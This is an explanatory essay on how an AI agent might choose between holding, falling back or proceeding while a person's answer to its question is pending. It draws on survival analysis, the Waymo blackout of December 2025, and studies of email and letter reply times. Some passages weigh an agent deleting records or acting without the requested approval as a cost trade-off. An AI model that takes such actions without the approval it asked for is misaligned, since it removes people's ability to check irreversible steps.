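# Waiting versus acting while a request for human help is unanswered

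## What is an agent choosing between while its request for help is unanswered?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. It may edit files, run commands, order goods or move data. Sooner or later it needs something that only a person can supply, such as a preference, a permission or a fact about what the person meant, so it sends a question. The person may answer within a minute, or may be asleep or have changed jobs. Until the answer comes, the agent must either wait or do something else, and waiting has disadvantages too.

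An agent's question can be ordinary. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that work for the same person and have both stopped. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Agents ask other questions to avoid serious damage. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for messages from agents to people, and counts deleting a database among the irreversible actions that need a person's approval. An agent that requests such approval stops at once and waits until someone allows or refuses the action. Liang and colleagues expect people to take minutes to hours to reply, and their protocol has no rule for what happens if nobody does.

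### Holding, falling back and proceeding

While its request is unanswered, an agent can *hold*, *fall back* or *proceed*. Holding means keeping the task where it is and waiting for the answer. Falling back means moving to a state that is safe without an answer, at a known loss. Proceeding means taking the questioned action without the answer. The options differ in how many choices they leave open. An agent that holds can still fall back or proceed later. An agent that falls back can usually start the task again, though it has already taken the loss, and an agent that proceeds may have no choices left.

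Suppose an agent is migrating a company's customer database to a new system. Partway through, it finds records that look like duplicates and asks the employee responsible for them whether to delete them. If the agent holds, the migration stays half done. If it falls back, it restores the old database and someone redoes the migration later. If it proceeds, it deletes the apparent duplicates, some of which may be records of separate customers.

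Holding often isn't the neutral choice it appears to be. In Liang and colleagues' demonstration of their protocol, an agent has patched the configuration of a checkout service that is leaking memory, and it then waits for an engineer's permission to restart the service. The patch takes effect only on restart, so the leak continues while the agent holds. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997; online copy 2013) had made the general point in a study of emergency medicine that the harm a delay does depends on the system's state during the delay. For a patient who is bleeding internally, the outcome depends on how long the bleeding lasts and also on what paramedics do in the meantime, such as giving fluids.

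Deciding what to do while a request is unanswered is also different from deciding whether to ask. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, lists five ways an agent may respond to missing information: ask and wait, ask while already going ahead, go ahead on assumptions that it flags, go ahead on assumptions that it doesn't, or silently leave out the part that depended on the missing fact. The first is holding and the next three are ways of proceeding. But the scheme classifies agents by their first response, so an agent that asks, waits an hour and then deletes the records anyway would count as one that asks and waits. That classification leaves out how long the agent waited and what it did next, which are what matter here.

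### The costs of each option

The choice between the options depends on four quantities. Three of them are losses, and the example needs a figure for each. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

The *holding cost* is the loss per hour while the agent holds. In the migration it is a constant $50 an hour, but real holding costs may vary. Horvitz and Seiver distinguish a cost that rises continuously with delay, a cost that is negligible until a deadline and large after it, and a cost whose deadline is uncertain. They measure all three by the "expected cost of delayed action", which is the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action at some later time.

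The cost of falling back is $600, paid once. That equals twelve hours of holding.

To estimate the cost of proceeding, the agent needs both the probability and the size of the possible harm. Deleting the records carries a 2% chance of an unrecoverable $20,000 loss and otherwise costs nothing, so the average loss is $400, the same as the cost of holding for eight hours. Proceeding is therefore $200 cheaper on average than falling back, but one time in fifty it costs more than thirty times as much as falling back. The arithmetic alone can't settle whether an average is a sensible way to judge such a gamble.

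If the data owner answers, the matter is settled and the agent has lost only the holding cost up to then, which is about $8 after ten minutes or $500 after ten hours. The comparison therefore depends on the fourth quantity, the chance that an answer arrives by a given time. Holding would easily beat both alternatives if the agent were sure of a reply within the hour, but it would waste $50 an hour if no reply were coming.

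### The chance of an answer by a given time

The *reply time* is the time from sending a request to receiving a usable answer. Statisticians already have tools for such durations, because medical researchers study the time until a patient relapses or dies, and engineers study the time until a part breaks.

The first tool is the *survival function*, S(t). *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, defines it as the probability that an individual survives from the starting point to time t. For requests, it is the share still unanswered at time t. If agents send 100 requests at nine o'clock and 40 are still unanswered at ten, S(1 hour) is 0.40, and the chance of an answer within the hour is 0.60.

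The second is the *hazard rate*, h(t): the rate at which answers arrive at time t among the requests still unanswered then. Suppose that 2 of those 40 leftover requests get an answer in the six minutes after ten. That is 5% in a tenth of an hour, so the hazard rate is about 0.5 per hour. The 60 requests already answered are not counted. The exact definition lets the six minutes shrink towards zero, as in the entry on failure rates in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. The same entry lists "force of mortality" as another name for the hazard rate. In the fields that use these terms, the event is a death or a breakdown, but here it is a welcome answer, so a high hazard rate is good.

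Clark and colleagues point out that each function determines the other. The relation is S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from 0 to t. The simplest case is a constant hazard, which gives the *exponential distribution*. Its mean is one divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 6 per hour means an average reply time of ten minutes, and a hazard of 0.1 per hour means ten hours. After one average reply time, 37% of requests are still open, and 5% are still open after three.

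The data owner in the migration example doesn't follow a single exponential. Of requests like this one, 70% get a reply with an exponential mean of 10 minutes, 25% get a reply with an exponential mean of 10 hours, and 5% never get one. One can picture the first group as reaching the owner at a desk, the second as reaching someone asleep or travelling, and the last as going to an address that nobody reads. The agent can't see which kind of request it has sent. With t in hours, the share still unanswered is

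S(t) = 0.70 · e^(−6t) + 0.25 · e^(−t/10) + 0.05

| Time since the request | Share still unanswered, S(t) | Holding cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 55% | $8 |
| 1 hour | 28% | $50 |
| 10 hours | 14% | $500 |
| 24 hours | 7% | $1,200 |

In the first hour, 72% of requests get a reply, and holding costs at most $50. Only another 14% get a reply in the next nine hours, which cost up to $450 more. S(t) never drops below 0.05, so one request in twenty never gets a reply, and an agent that only ever holds would keep paying indefinitely.

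Reply times like these are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very long values are far more common than an exponential distribution allows. In the example, requests that are eventually answered have an average reply time of about 2.75 hours, and about one in 42 of them takes more than a day. If reply times followed a single exponential distribution with the same average, only about one in 6,000 would take that long. An agent that knew the average and assumed an exponential distribution would therefore underestimate how often replies take more than a day by a factor of about 145.

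Nair, Wierman and Zwart remark in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that five people from different fields are likely to define "heavy-tailed" in five different ways. Their own definition is stricter than the comparison above, since it requires the tail to be heavier than that of *every* exponential distribution. A mixture of two exponentials doesn't meet that standard, because far enough out only the slow group is left, and an exponential with a mean of eleven hours eventually has a heavier tail. The 5% of requests that never get an answer change this, because a curve that levels off at 0.05 ends up above every curve that falls to zero. The distinction matters less to an agent deciding over hours or days than to a mathematician, because the excess of long waits can hurt the agent only during the period when it has to choose.

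### Where the question comes from

Research on weighing action against delay predates today's agents. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991; online copy 2013) studied decisions in which the correct action loses value the longer it is delayed. As that value falls, the decision-maker needs to be more certain that the action is correct to justify taking it.

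A few years later, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) included asking a person in the calculation. It described LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of LookOut's choice and the user's true intention. LookOut weighted these values by the estimated probability and took the option with the highest expected value.

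Suppose the only options are acting and doing nothing, and an unwanted calendar window is three times as bad for the user as a missed offer of help. Acting is then better only if the probability that the user wants the window is above 75%. Asking is usually best at intermediate probabilities, because a needless question annoys the user less than a needless action, but a wanted action is better without a question first. LookOut therefore used two thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the upper one.

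If the user ignored LookOut's question, the program waited for a while, displayed an apology and disappeared. It waited longer or shorter depending on how likely the user was to want the service, and extended the wait if it detected the user saying something like "hmmm". Waiting took up a little screen space, withdrawing did almost no harm, and a wrong guess left the user with a stray appointment to close. An agent that has half-migrated a database can't withdraw so easily.

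The harder case came up in research on adjustable autonomy, which studies systems that pass decisions back and forth between themselves and people. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002; online copy 2011) discusses an office-assistant system called Electric Elves. It treats the reply time as uncertain and allows for no reply at all, noting that an agent that hands over a decision by email may not know whether the person ever read the message. Its calculation uses the quality of each party's decision, the probability of a response at each moment, the loss from delay, and the loss from rearranging the task to gain time. These are close to the quantities in the migration example, with rearranging the task roughly taking the place of falling back.

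In Wang and colleagues' model, which they place in this line of work, a question stays pending until the person answers or the agent finds the information itself. Meanwhile, the agent can do any work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available with the same probability in every period, so a single waiting question has a constant hazard of being answered. Waiting times therefore have no heavy tail, and every question would eventually get an answer.

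Many formal models of asking for help leave out the wait. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a mentor shows the right action in the same time step as the question, before the agent acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) limits the number of questions but includes no penalty for waiting for a reply. When the answer is instant, S(t) falls to zero at once and the holding cost never applies.

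## What does it cost to pause and wait?

A paused agent may still be holding something that people or other agents need, such as a locked file or a lane of traffic. The situation it asked about keeps changing, so the answer can be wrong by the time it arrives. A safe state it could have reached at the start can become harder or impossible to reach. The migration example reduces these effects to $50 an hour for holding and a fixed $600 for falling back, but the effects of a real pause are less simple. Robotaxis provide an unusually good public record of them, because they wait for answers in the street and regulators ask afterwards what happened.

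### The San Francisco blackout

A Waymo self-driving taxi in an ambiguous situation can send a request to a *remote assistant*, a person in an operations centre who gives advice but doesn't steer. The cars treat a traffic signal without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from an assistant before going and stays stopped until the reply comes.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. 829 of its vehicles drove in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm. Some signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation began to rise well above their usual level, and the human assistants took longer to reply. Some cars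 sat at dark intersections waiting for replies, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

California counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least 120 seconds and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo's 829 cars had 1,593 of these events in the affected area, about two per car, and over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The authority's summary mistakenly gives the number of stops, over 1,500, as the number of stalled robotaxis.

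Waymo said that not all the stops in the total happened at dark signals, and that some may have come from other drivers' erratic behaviour, traffic jams, or a car waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It also argued that nobody can tell whether a car needed the help it got without an expert review of each stop. Waymo had reported in an earlier post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings can't have involved a long stop. But the 96% figure doesn't show how long the stops lasted, because it includes any car that eventually drove on, whether after three minutes or forty. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

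The city gives its own account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of its emergency services too. The agency found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. A fire crew responding to a call at 5:32 pm found another blocking the street. In seven of the reports, an immobilised Waymo was blocking a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles was delayed 41 minutes.

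SFMTA thinks these numbers are too low, because staff put their jobs before record-keeping, but it admits that it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout. Slow replies to the cars' requests can't explain all of the harm. At around 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests, firefighters had to move a Waymo at the substation where the outage began.

City staff then had to wait for Waymo as well. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company about a car that was keeping a fire engine from a fire, one of five such messages he sent in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power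 outages*.

### Many requests at once

A small team can normally serve a large fleet because the cars need help at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. That is plenty when each car rarely asks for help and the reasons are unrelated, but in the blackout hundreds of cars had the same reason to ask on the same evening.

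In the migration example, the cost rises quickly when many agents ask the same person at once. Suppose a company runs 24 such migrations and a faulty import creates apparent duplicates in all of them at the same moment. All 24 agents ask the same data owner, who is at a desk and answers the questions one at a time, spending five minutes on each. The first agent waits five minutes and the last waits two hours. Together they wait 25 hours, which costs $1,250. If the questions had arrived on 24 different days, each agent would have waited five minutes and the total would have been $100. When *n* questions arrive at once and each takes *s* minutes, the total wait is *s* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 minutes, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the cost.

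In that example the holding cost per agent stays the same. In San Francisco it rose along with the reply times, because a stopped car does more harm on a jammed street that ambulances are trying to get through. Estimates based on averages miss this. For example, an agent might ask one question a day. On 99 days in 100, the answer takes six minutes and holding costs $10 an hour, so the wait costs $1. On the hundredth day, something has gone wrong for everybody, the answer takes two hours and holding costs $500 an hour, so the wait costs $1,000. The true average is about $11 a day, but multiplying the average wait (about seven minutes) by the average holding cost (about $15 an hour) gives less than $2, because that calculation ignores the fact that the long wait and the high holding cost fall on the same day.

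A badly run queue can make things worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that the company had no adequate way to sort and assign requests once there were more than its assistants could handle. He was speculating, but he based this on problems he had seen across the industry. He also noticed that pictures from that Saturday showed some robotaxis blocking others. Helping the car at the back achieves nothing until the car at the front moves, so the order of the answers matters as well as their number, and a system that treats each car as independent can't take account of which car is blocking which.

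Network speed has little to do with any of this. *Latency* is the time a message takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Waymo gives a median of 150 milliseconds one way for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, asked seven companies for such figures, got them from five and treated the differences as a safety concern. The differences could matter if the assistant sees a slightly old picture of the road. But an unanswered request spends nearly all its time waiting for a person to pick it up, look at it and decide. Waymo says a reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including that human part. The shortest stop that California counts is 800 times as long as a 150-millisecond transmission, and a faster network would not have shortened the queue.

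Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the context they lacked. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo product director telling the March hearing that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In effect, one person answers the question once for the whole fleet. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At the hearing, its representatives described a triage system for operational problems and more training for hotline staff, but didn't say when Waymo would have more people to answer requests.

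These changes should work well in the next blackout, but they would help less in an event that nobody has prepared a message for. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in catastrophic failures. Zoox, another robotaxi company, said in its reply to Senator Markey's inquiry that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, makes robotaxis unavailable, brings in more assistants or moves work to another centre. That approach doesn't require anyone to foresee the cause of a surge in requests.

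Rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and to direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. These limits do not cover a car's requests to its company's own assistants.

### Stopping in place and reaching a safe state

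When a vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip, it can lower the risk of a crash by reaching a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation. In practice it usually means pulling off to the side of the road, so a car parked at the kerb has reached a minimal risk condition, but a car stopped at a dark intersection has not.

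The standard can leave the difference unclear. Smith has argued for years that it should set a minimum requirement for what counts as minimal risk. In his view, a system that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help belongs at level 4, where the car needs no human to take over. A system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3, where the car does need a human to take over.

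Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if an assistant doesn't respond "for whatever reason". Waymo's letter to the senator describes a similar fallback for a lost or unstable connection, in which the car drives on until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. But a backlog of requests leaves the connection intact, so it won't trigger that fallback. By Waymo's account, the cars that asked for confirmation on 20 December waited until an assistant dealt with the request, in some cases at the intersection.

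An agent also needs space to reach a safe state, and that space can disappear while it waits. Markey's office points out that companies assume their cars can get off the road without an assistant's guidance. That is easy on an empty street, but in a traffic jam the car may be two lanes from the kerb.

After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in San Francisco traffic (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Waymo said the congestion left some of them idling until their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove several cars (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). An hour earlier, those cars could still have driven to a parking space. Traffic was the cause, with no sign that unanswered requests were to blame, but the same thing can happen to any agent that uses up fuel, battery or money while it waits.

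The same problem affects a whole fleet. On the day of the blackout, reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. Delayed reporting and the continuing blackout may explain some of that, but several hundred cars can't leave a gridlocked area quickly, and the company brought them back in waves. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. An earlier suspension would have cost the company more fares, but the streets would have been clearer. In the migration example, falling back costs $600 however long the agent has waited, but with a live database, each hour of new orders would probably make restoring the old version more expensive.

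### Approvals that go out of date

An answer is based on what the person saw when they checked, so it can be out of date by the time the agent reads it. Suppose the data owner checks the apparent duplicates at nine o'clock and approves the deletion, but the agent doesn't get the message until noon. By then a customer has placed an order under one of the records, so the approval is no longer correct.

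Robotaxi companies have two defences against outdated advice. One is to check the advice against current conditions before acting on it. Waymo's letter describes a car that received a suggested path, waited because a cyclist was about to enter it, and followed the path once the road was clear. Zoox likewise told the senator that its vehicles won't act on stale guidance that conflicts with current conditions. The other defence is an expiry time. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, blocks expired commands. Expiry is simpler, but during an overload it lengthens the queue that delayed the approval, because an agent whose approval has lapsed has to ask again.

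Checking works only if the agent can recognise what has changed. Markey's office cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The office says the assistant may have seen outdated images but doesn't establish this. Either way, the car's own check didn't catch the error. The database agent would be worse off if the relevant change were something it couldn't see, such as a phone call between the customer and the sales department.

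Questions also go out of date, often because the problem has been resolved. According to Waymo's letter, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests by themselves before an assistant answers, because the obstruction moves or the car gets a better view. An agent that solves its problem this way should withdraw the question so that nobody spends time on it while other agents are waiting.

### How the holding cost grows

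The harm from a pause can grow at a steady rate, accelerate, or stop growing once a deadline has passed. In the migration example, it grows steadily, at $50 an hour.

When a stationary robotaxi blocks a street, the total delay grows faster the longer it waits. If ten cars a minute arrive behind it and none can get past, 20 cars are waiting after two minutes and 100 after ten. The total delay grows with the square of the time, from 20 car-minutes after two minutes to 500 after ten, not counting the time the queue takes to clear. The harm from waiting accelerates like this whenever the number of people or agents affected keeps growing.

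The third kind could come from a contract that charges $50 for each hour a delivery is late, up to $600. The loss stops growing after twelve hours. The deadline costs that Horvitz and Seiver describe can be more abrupt, as when a discount ends at midnight.

The table compares the migration's constant cost with an invented accelerating cost, (25/6)*t*² dollars, and with the late fee. All three reach $600 at twelve hours.

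| Time spent holding | Constant | Accelerating | Capped at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $50 | $4 | $50 |
| 6 hours | $300 | $150 | $300 |
| 12 hours | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| 24 hours | $1,200 | $2,400 | $600 |

An agent that has waited twelve hours can't get the $600 back in any of these cases, so only the cost of waiting longer should affect what it does next. The thirteenth hour costs $50 if the rate is constant, about $104 if it accelerates and nothing if the total is capped. An agent that has missed a deadline may therefore have little reason to stop waiting, although it had a very good reason shortly before the deadline. When the cost accelerates, a pause that was sensible at first can become a mistake even if nothing about the question or the person has changed.

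### Pausing as the default

There is still a good case for pausing by default, because it usually preserves the option to act later, while a wrong action may be irreversible. An agent is also most likely to act wrongly when it is unsure. For a single robotaxi on an ordinary day, waiting a few seconds at an intersection barely inconveniences the passenger, but driving into crossing traffic could kill someone. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

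The argument assumes that the agent can stay where it is without doing much harm. A coding agent blocked by a question mostly delays its own task, unless others need the files it has locked, but a car stopped in an intersection delays everyone who wants to cross. Most of the burden of Waymo's pauses fell on people who had no part in the decision, including whoever was waiting for that ambulance. If the holding cost includes only the passenger's lost time, the calculation will favor holding for far too long.

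Whether waiting is a good default also depends on how many other agents do it. One cautious car waiting at a dark traffic signal is a minor nuisance. When hundreds wait at once, the caution that protects each car also causes them to fill the streets and delays the answers they need. Koopman called this a failure of operational management, since the company couldn't help so many cars at once, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

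The alternative, withdrawing the whole fleet at the first sign of trouble, also has drawbacks. On 20 December the cars handled dark signals without notable problems for about five hours, so a suspension at noon would have left thousands of people to find another ride before any difficulty had appeared. The rise in requests at around 5 pm was a better warning, and Waymo's new alert monitors for it. But the alert covers requests about dark traffic signals. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company suspended service in the city again on 18 November 2026, this time because its cars couldn't get through flooded streets and several had already caused traffic jams.

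## How long do people take to answer?

Most of the evidence on reply times comes from email and from the letters of famous scientists, because both leave a record of who wrote to whom and when. Records of people answering AI agents are newer and much less extensive. None of these sources measures how fast a particular person answers a particular kind of question, which is what an agent would ideally know. In all of them, though, most answers come quickly and a few take extremely long.

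### Email between regular correspondents

In *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015) studied 2 million Yahoo Mail users who had opted in to such research and who sent and received 16 billion emails over several months. The reply times come from the 187 million emails exchanged by 1.3 million pairs of these users, where each person had replied to the other at least five times. The researchers grouped each pair's emails by subject line and measured the time from one person's message to the other's reply. If someone sent several messages before getting a reply, they measured from the first.

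Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day. The most common reply time was two minutes. But the average was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours, which is nearly 25 times the median. In an exponential distribution the average is only 1.44 times the median, so a small number of very late replies must be raising the average here. The data owner in the migration example replies faster than these correspondents, with half of the answers arriving within about 11 minutes and a smaller share taking more than a day.

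These figures cover only messages that got a reply, between people who were already in the habit of replying to each other. If one message in five never got a reply, only 40% of all messages would have an answer after 47 minutes, not 50%. An agent writing to someone for the first time should expect fewer or slower replies.

Kooti and colleagues found that users replied to about 25% of their emails on days when they received few, and to less than 5% on days when they received about 100. Much of that mail was advertising or other automatic messages, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often a sincere question is never answered. But even among emails from people the user had written to, the share that got a reply fell as the number of emails rose.

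People replied faster as their email load rose. Kooti and colleagues suggest that busy people check their inboxes more often and answer the most recent messages. They also found that busy people write shorter replies. Overload therefore leads mostly to missing answers, so a person with an overloaded inbox can have a short median reply time and still be a poor choice for an urgent question.

People replied faster to short emails and to emails without attachments. The median reply time was 32 minutes without an attachment and 56 minutes with one. This suggests that an agent should keep its question short, although short questions may get faster replies because they tend to be easier. The best single predictor of reply time was how quickly the same person had replied before. The researchers divided replies into three equal-sized groups, with boundaries at 15 and 164 minutes. Their model still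 chose the right group less than 60% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

### The priority-queue explanation

Someone who usually answers within the hour may occasionally take weeks. The physicist Albert-László Barabási argued in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005) that this happens because people do their most important tasks first. He used records from a university email server covering 3,188 accounts over 83 days. For the user whose replies he plotted, the reply times fitted a *power law*, in which the density of replies at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(−α), with α close to 1.

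In his model, a person keeps a list with a fixed number of tasks, each with a random priority between 0 and 1. At each step the person does the task with the highest priority and replaces it with a new task, also with a random priority. The person does the new task next if it outranks everything else on the list, but if its priority is low, newer tasks keep getting done before it. Since the person does important tasks quickly, the list fills up with unimportant ones, and some of those wait a very long time.

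Barabási also varied how often the person picked a task at random. When random picks were rare, the waits in his simulations had a power-law tail with an exponent of 1, even with only two tasks on the list. When the person always picked at random, the waits were exponential. Taking tasks in order of arrival also gives an exponential tail, as long as no single task takes extremely long.

The exponent depends on how strongly priority affects which task a person does next. Suppose the chance of doing a task in a given step is *x*^γ, where *x* is the task's priority and a larger γ gives priority more influence. The task's average wait is then *x*^(−γ) steps. If every task waited exactly its average, only tasks with a priority below *t*^(−1/γ) would wait longer than *t*. Priorities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the share of tasks still waiting is S(*t*) = *t*^(−1/γ), and the density of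 waiting times is proportional to *t*^(−(1+1/γ)). As γ grows, the person comes closer to always doing the top task, and the exponent approaches 1.

If this is right, how long a question waits for an answer depends on how it ranks against everything else the person asked could be doing, including things unrelated to email.

### Darwin's and Einstein's letters

Oliveira and Barabási (2005), in *Human Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in letters. For each letter that Charles Darwin or Albert Einstein received, they counted his next letter to the sender as the reply. Darwin sent 63% of his replies within ten days and Einstein 53%, but some took months or years. In October 1921 Einstein answered a letter from September 1920, explaining that he was working through "a mountain of correspondence". The reply times again fitted a power law, this time with an exponent of about 3/2.

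Darwin answered 32% of the letters he received and Einstein answered 24%. Combined with the ten-day figures, these rates mean that Darwin answered about 20% of all his letters within ten days, and Einstein about 13%.

The researchers adapted the queue model so that the pile of letters no longer has a fixed size. Letters arrive at one rate and the scientist answers them at another, always taking the most important one next. If letters arrive faster than he can answer them, the pile grows and some never get a reply. In simulations of this overload, the waits for letters that do get a reply still follow a power law with an exponent of 3/2. So in this model, overload leads to both very late answers and missing ones.

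The archives are incomplete, however, and Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues note in *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* that a missing letter can make a reply seem later than it was. They argue that random losses would lengthen exponential waits without turning them into a power law. This supports the shape of the curve, but the response rates are less reliable because a lost reply looks the same as no reply.

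### Power law or log-normal?

Daniel Stouffer, Dean Malmgren and Luís Amaral reanalysed the university emails and disagreed with nearly everything Barabási had concluded. They published a short *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* in 2005 and a longer paper, *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, in 2006.

Stouffer and colleagues proposed a *log-normal* distribution instead of a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the reply time follows a bell curve. A mixture of two log-normals fitted the replies even better, with most replies in a group centred on about an hour and the rest in a group centred on about two days. They compared the candidate distributions user by user with Bayes' rule. Even when they started with a 95% probability that the power law was correct, that probability fell to practically zero long before they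 reached the last of their 724 users.

The critics also found problems with the data. The server didn't record which emails were replies, so if one person wrote to another and got an unrelated email three days later, the analysis counted it as a three-day reply. Barabási's plot also included replies sent in under six seconds. Two of the critics tested this by answering about twenty emails as fast as they could, typing only "yes", and couldn't reply in under six seconds.

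Their objections to the queue model were more damaging. Once the model settles, almost all the tasks on the list have extremely low priority, so the person does nearly every new task immediately. With the settings Barabási used for one case, a person handling 100 emails a day would take about 300 years to reach that stage.

In their *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, Barabási, Goh and Vázquez said that the two curves have the same leading behaviour and differ only in how they eventually bend downwards, which nobody could settle with such short records. They also argued that the clock should start when the recipient first has a chance to read the message. They took the recipient's next outgoing email as a sign of being at the computer, and found that people answered many messages right then. Stouffer and colleagues replied that the next outgoing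 email doesn't mark when someone reads a message either. For an agent that loses something by waiting, the disagreement about the clock doesn't matter, because the losses start when it sends the question.

The statistical evidence favors the log-normal over the power law. *Are human interactivity times lognormal?* (Blenn and Van Mieghem, 2015) shows that recording times too coarsely can make a log-normal look like a power law. The times between new followers on the website Digg looked log-normal when measured to the second, but could pass for a power law when rounded to the hour. The same thing may have happened with Darwin's and Einstein's letters, which carry dates but no times. Still, people probably do answer what matters to them first, as Barabási's model assumes, even if they don't keep a ranked list in their heads as the model describes.

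### What the dispute changes for someone waiting

The exponent of a power law is easy to misread. It usually describes the density of replies, but someone who is waiting needs S(*t*), the share still unanswered, which is the area under the density from *t* onwards. For a density of *c* · *t*^(−3/2), that area is

S(*t*) = 2*c* / √*t*

So the share still unanswered is inversely proportional to the square root of time. Waiting four times as long halves it, and waiting a hundred times as long cuts it to a tenth. Someone who mistook 3/2 for the exponent of S(*t*) would expect the hundredfold wait to cut it to a thousandth. The average of a pure power law like this is infinite, so the average of any real sample depends mostly on its few slowest replies. If the exponent is 1 instead of 3/2, replies are slower still, and as many arrive between one day and ten days as between one minute and ten minutes.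 Such a law has to stop holding at some point, or the shares would add up to more than 100%.

A log-normal distribution with a median of 47 minutes and a standard deviation of 2.7 on the natural-log scale comes close to the Yahoo figures, with about a third of replies within 15 minutes, two thirds within 164 minutes and 90% within a day. This doesn't show that each person's replies are log-normal, since the figures pool 2 million people. To show how much the choice of curve matters, the table compares this distribution with a curve that matches it at one day and then falls as the square root of time, as the letters did.

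| Time since the request | Still unanswered, log-normal | Still unanswered, square-root law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 10% |
| 1 week | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| 30 days | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 year | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The two differ by less than a factor of two after a week, but by a factor of nearly twenty after a year. In the migration, holding for a week costs $8,400, fourteen times as much as falling back, so an agent that waited long enough to notice the difference would already have made an expensive mistake. The shape of the far tail matters more to someone who can hold cheaply for months or who plans around an average.

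Both columns also leave out requests that never get an answer. In the migration example, these make up 5% of all requests, which is more than the share still unanswered after a week under either curve. For most agents, the share of requests that are never answered probably matters more than the choice between a power law and a log-normal, but researchers have put much less effort into measuring it.

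### Nights, weekends and bursts

The heavy tails may instead arise simply because people sleep and take weekends off. *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues, 2009) models when people send email, using 394 of the university accounts. In the model, a person starts email sessions at a rate that depends on the hour and the day of the week. During each session, they send a burst of further emails at a constant average rate. The model doesn't involve people ranking tasks or making any decisions about them.

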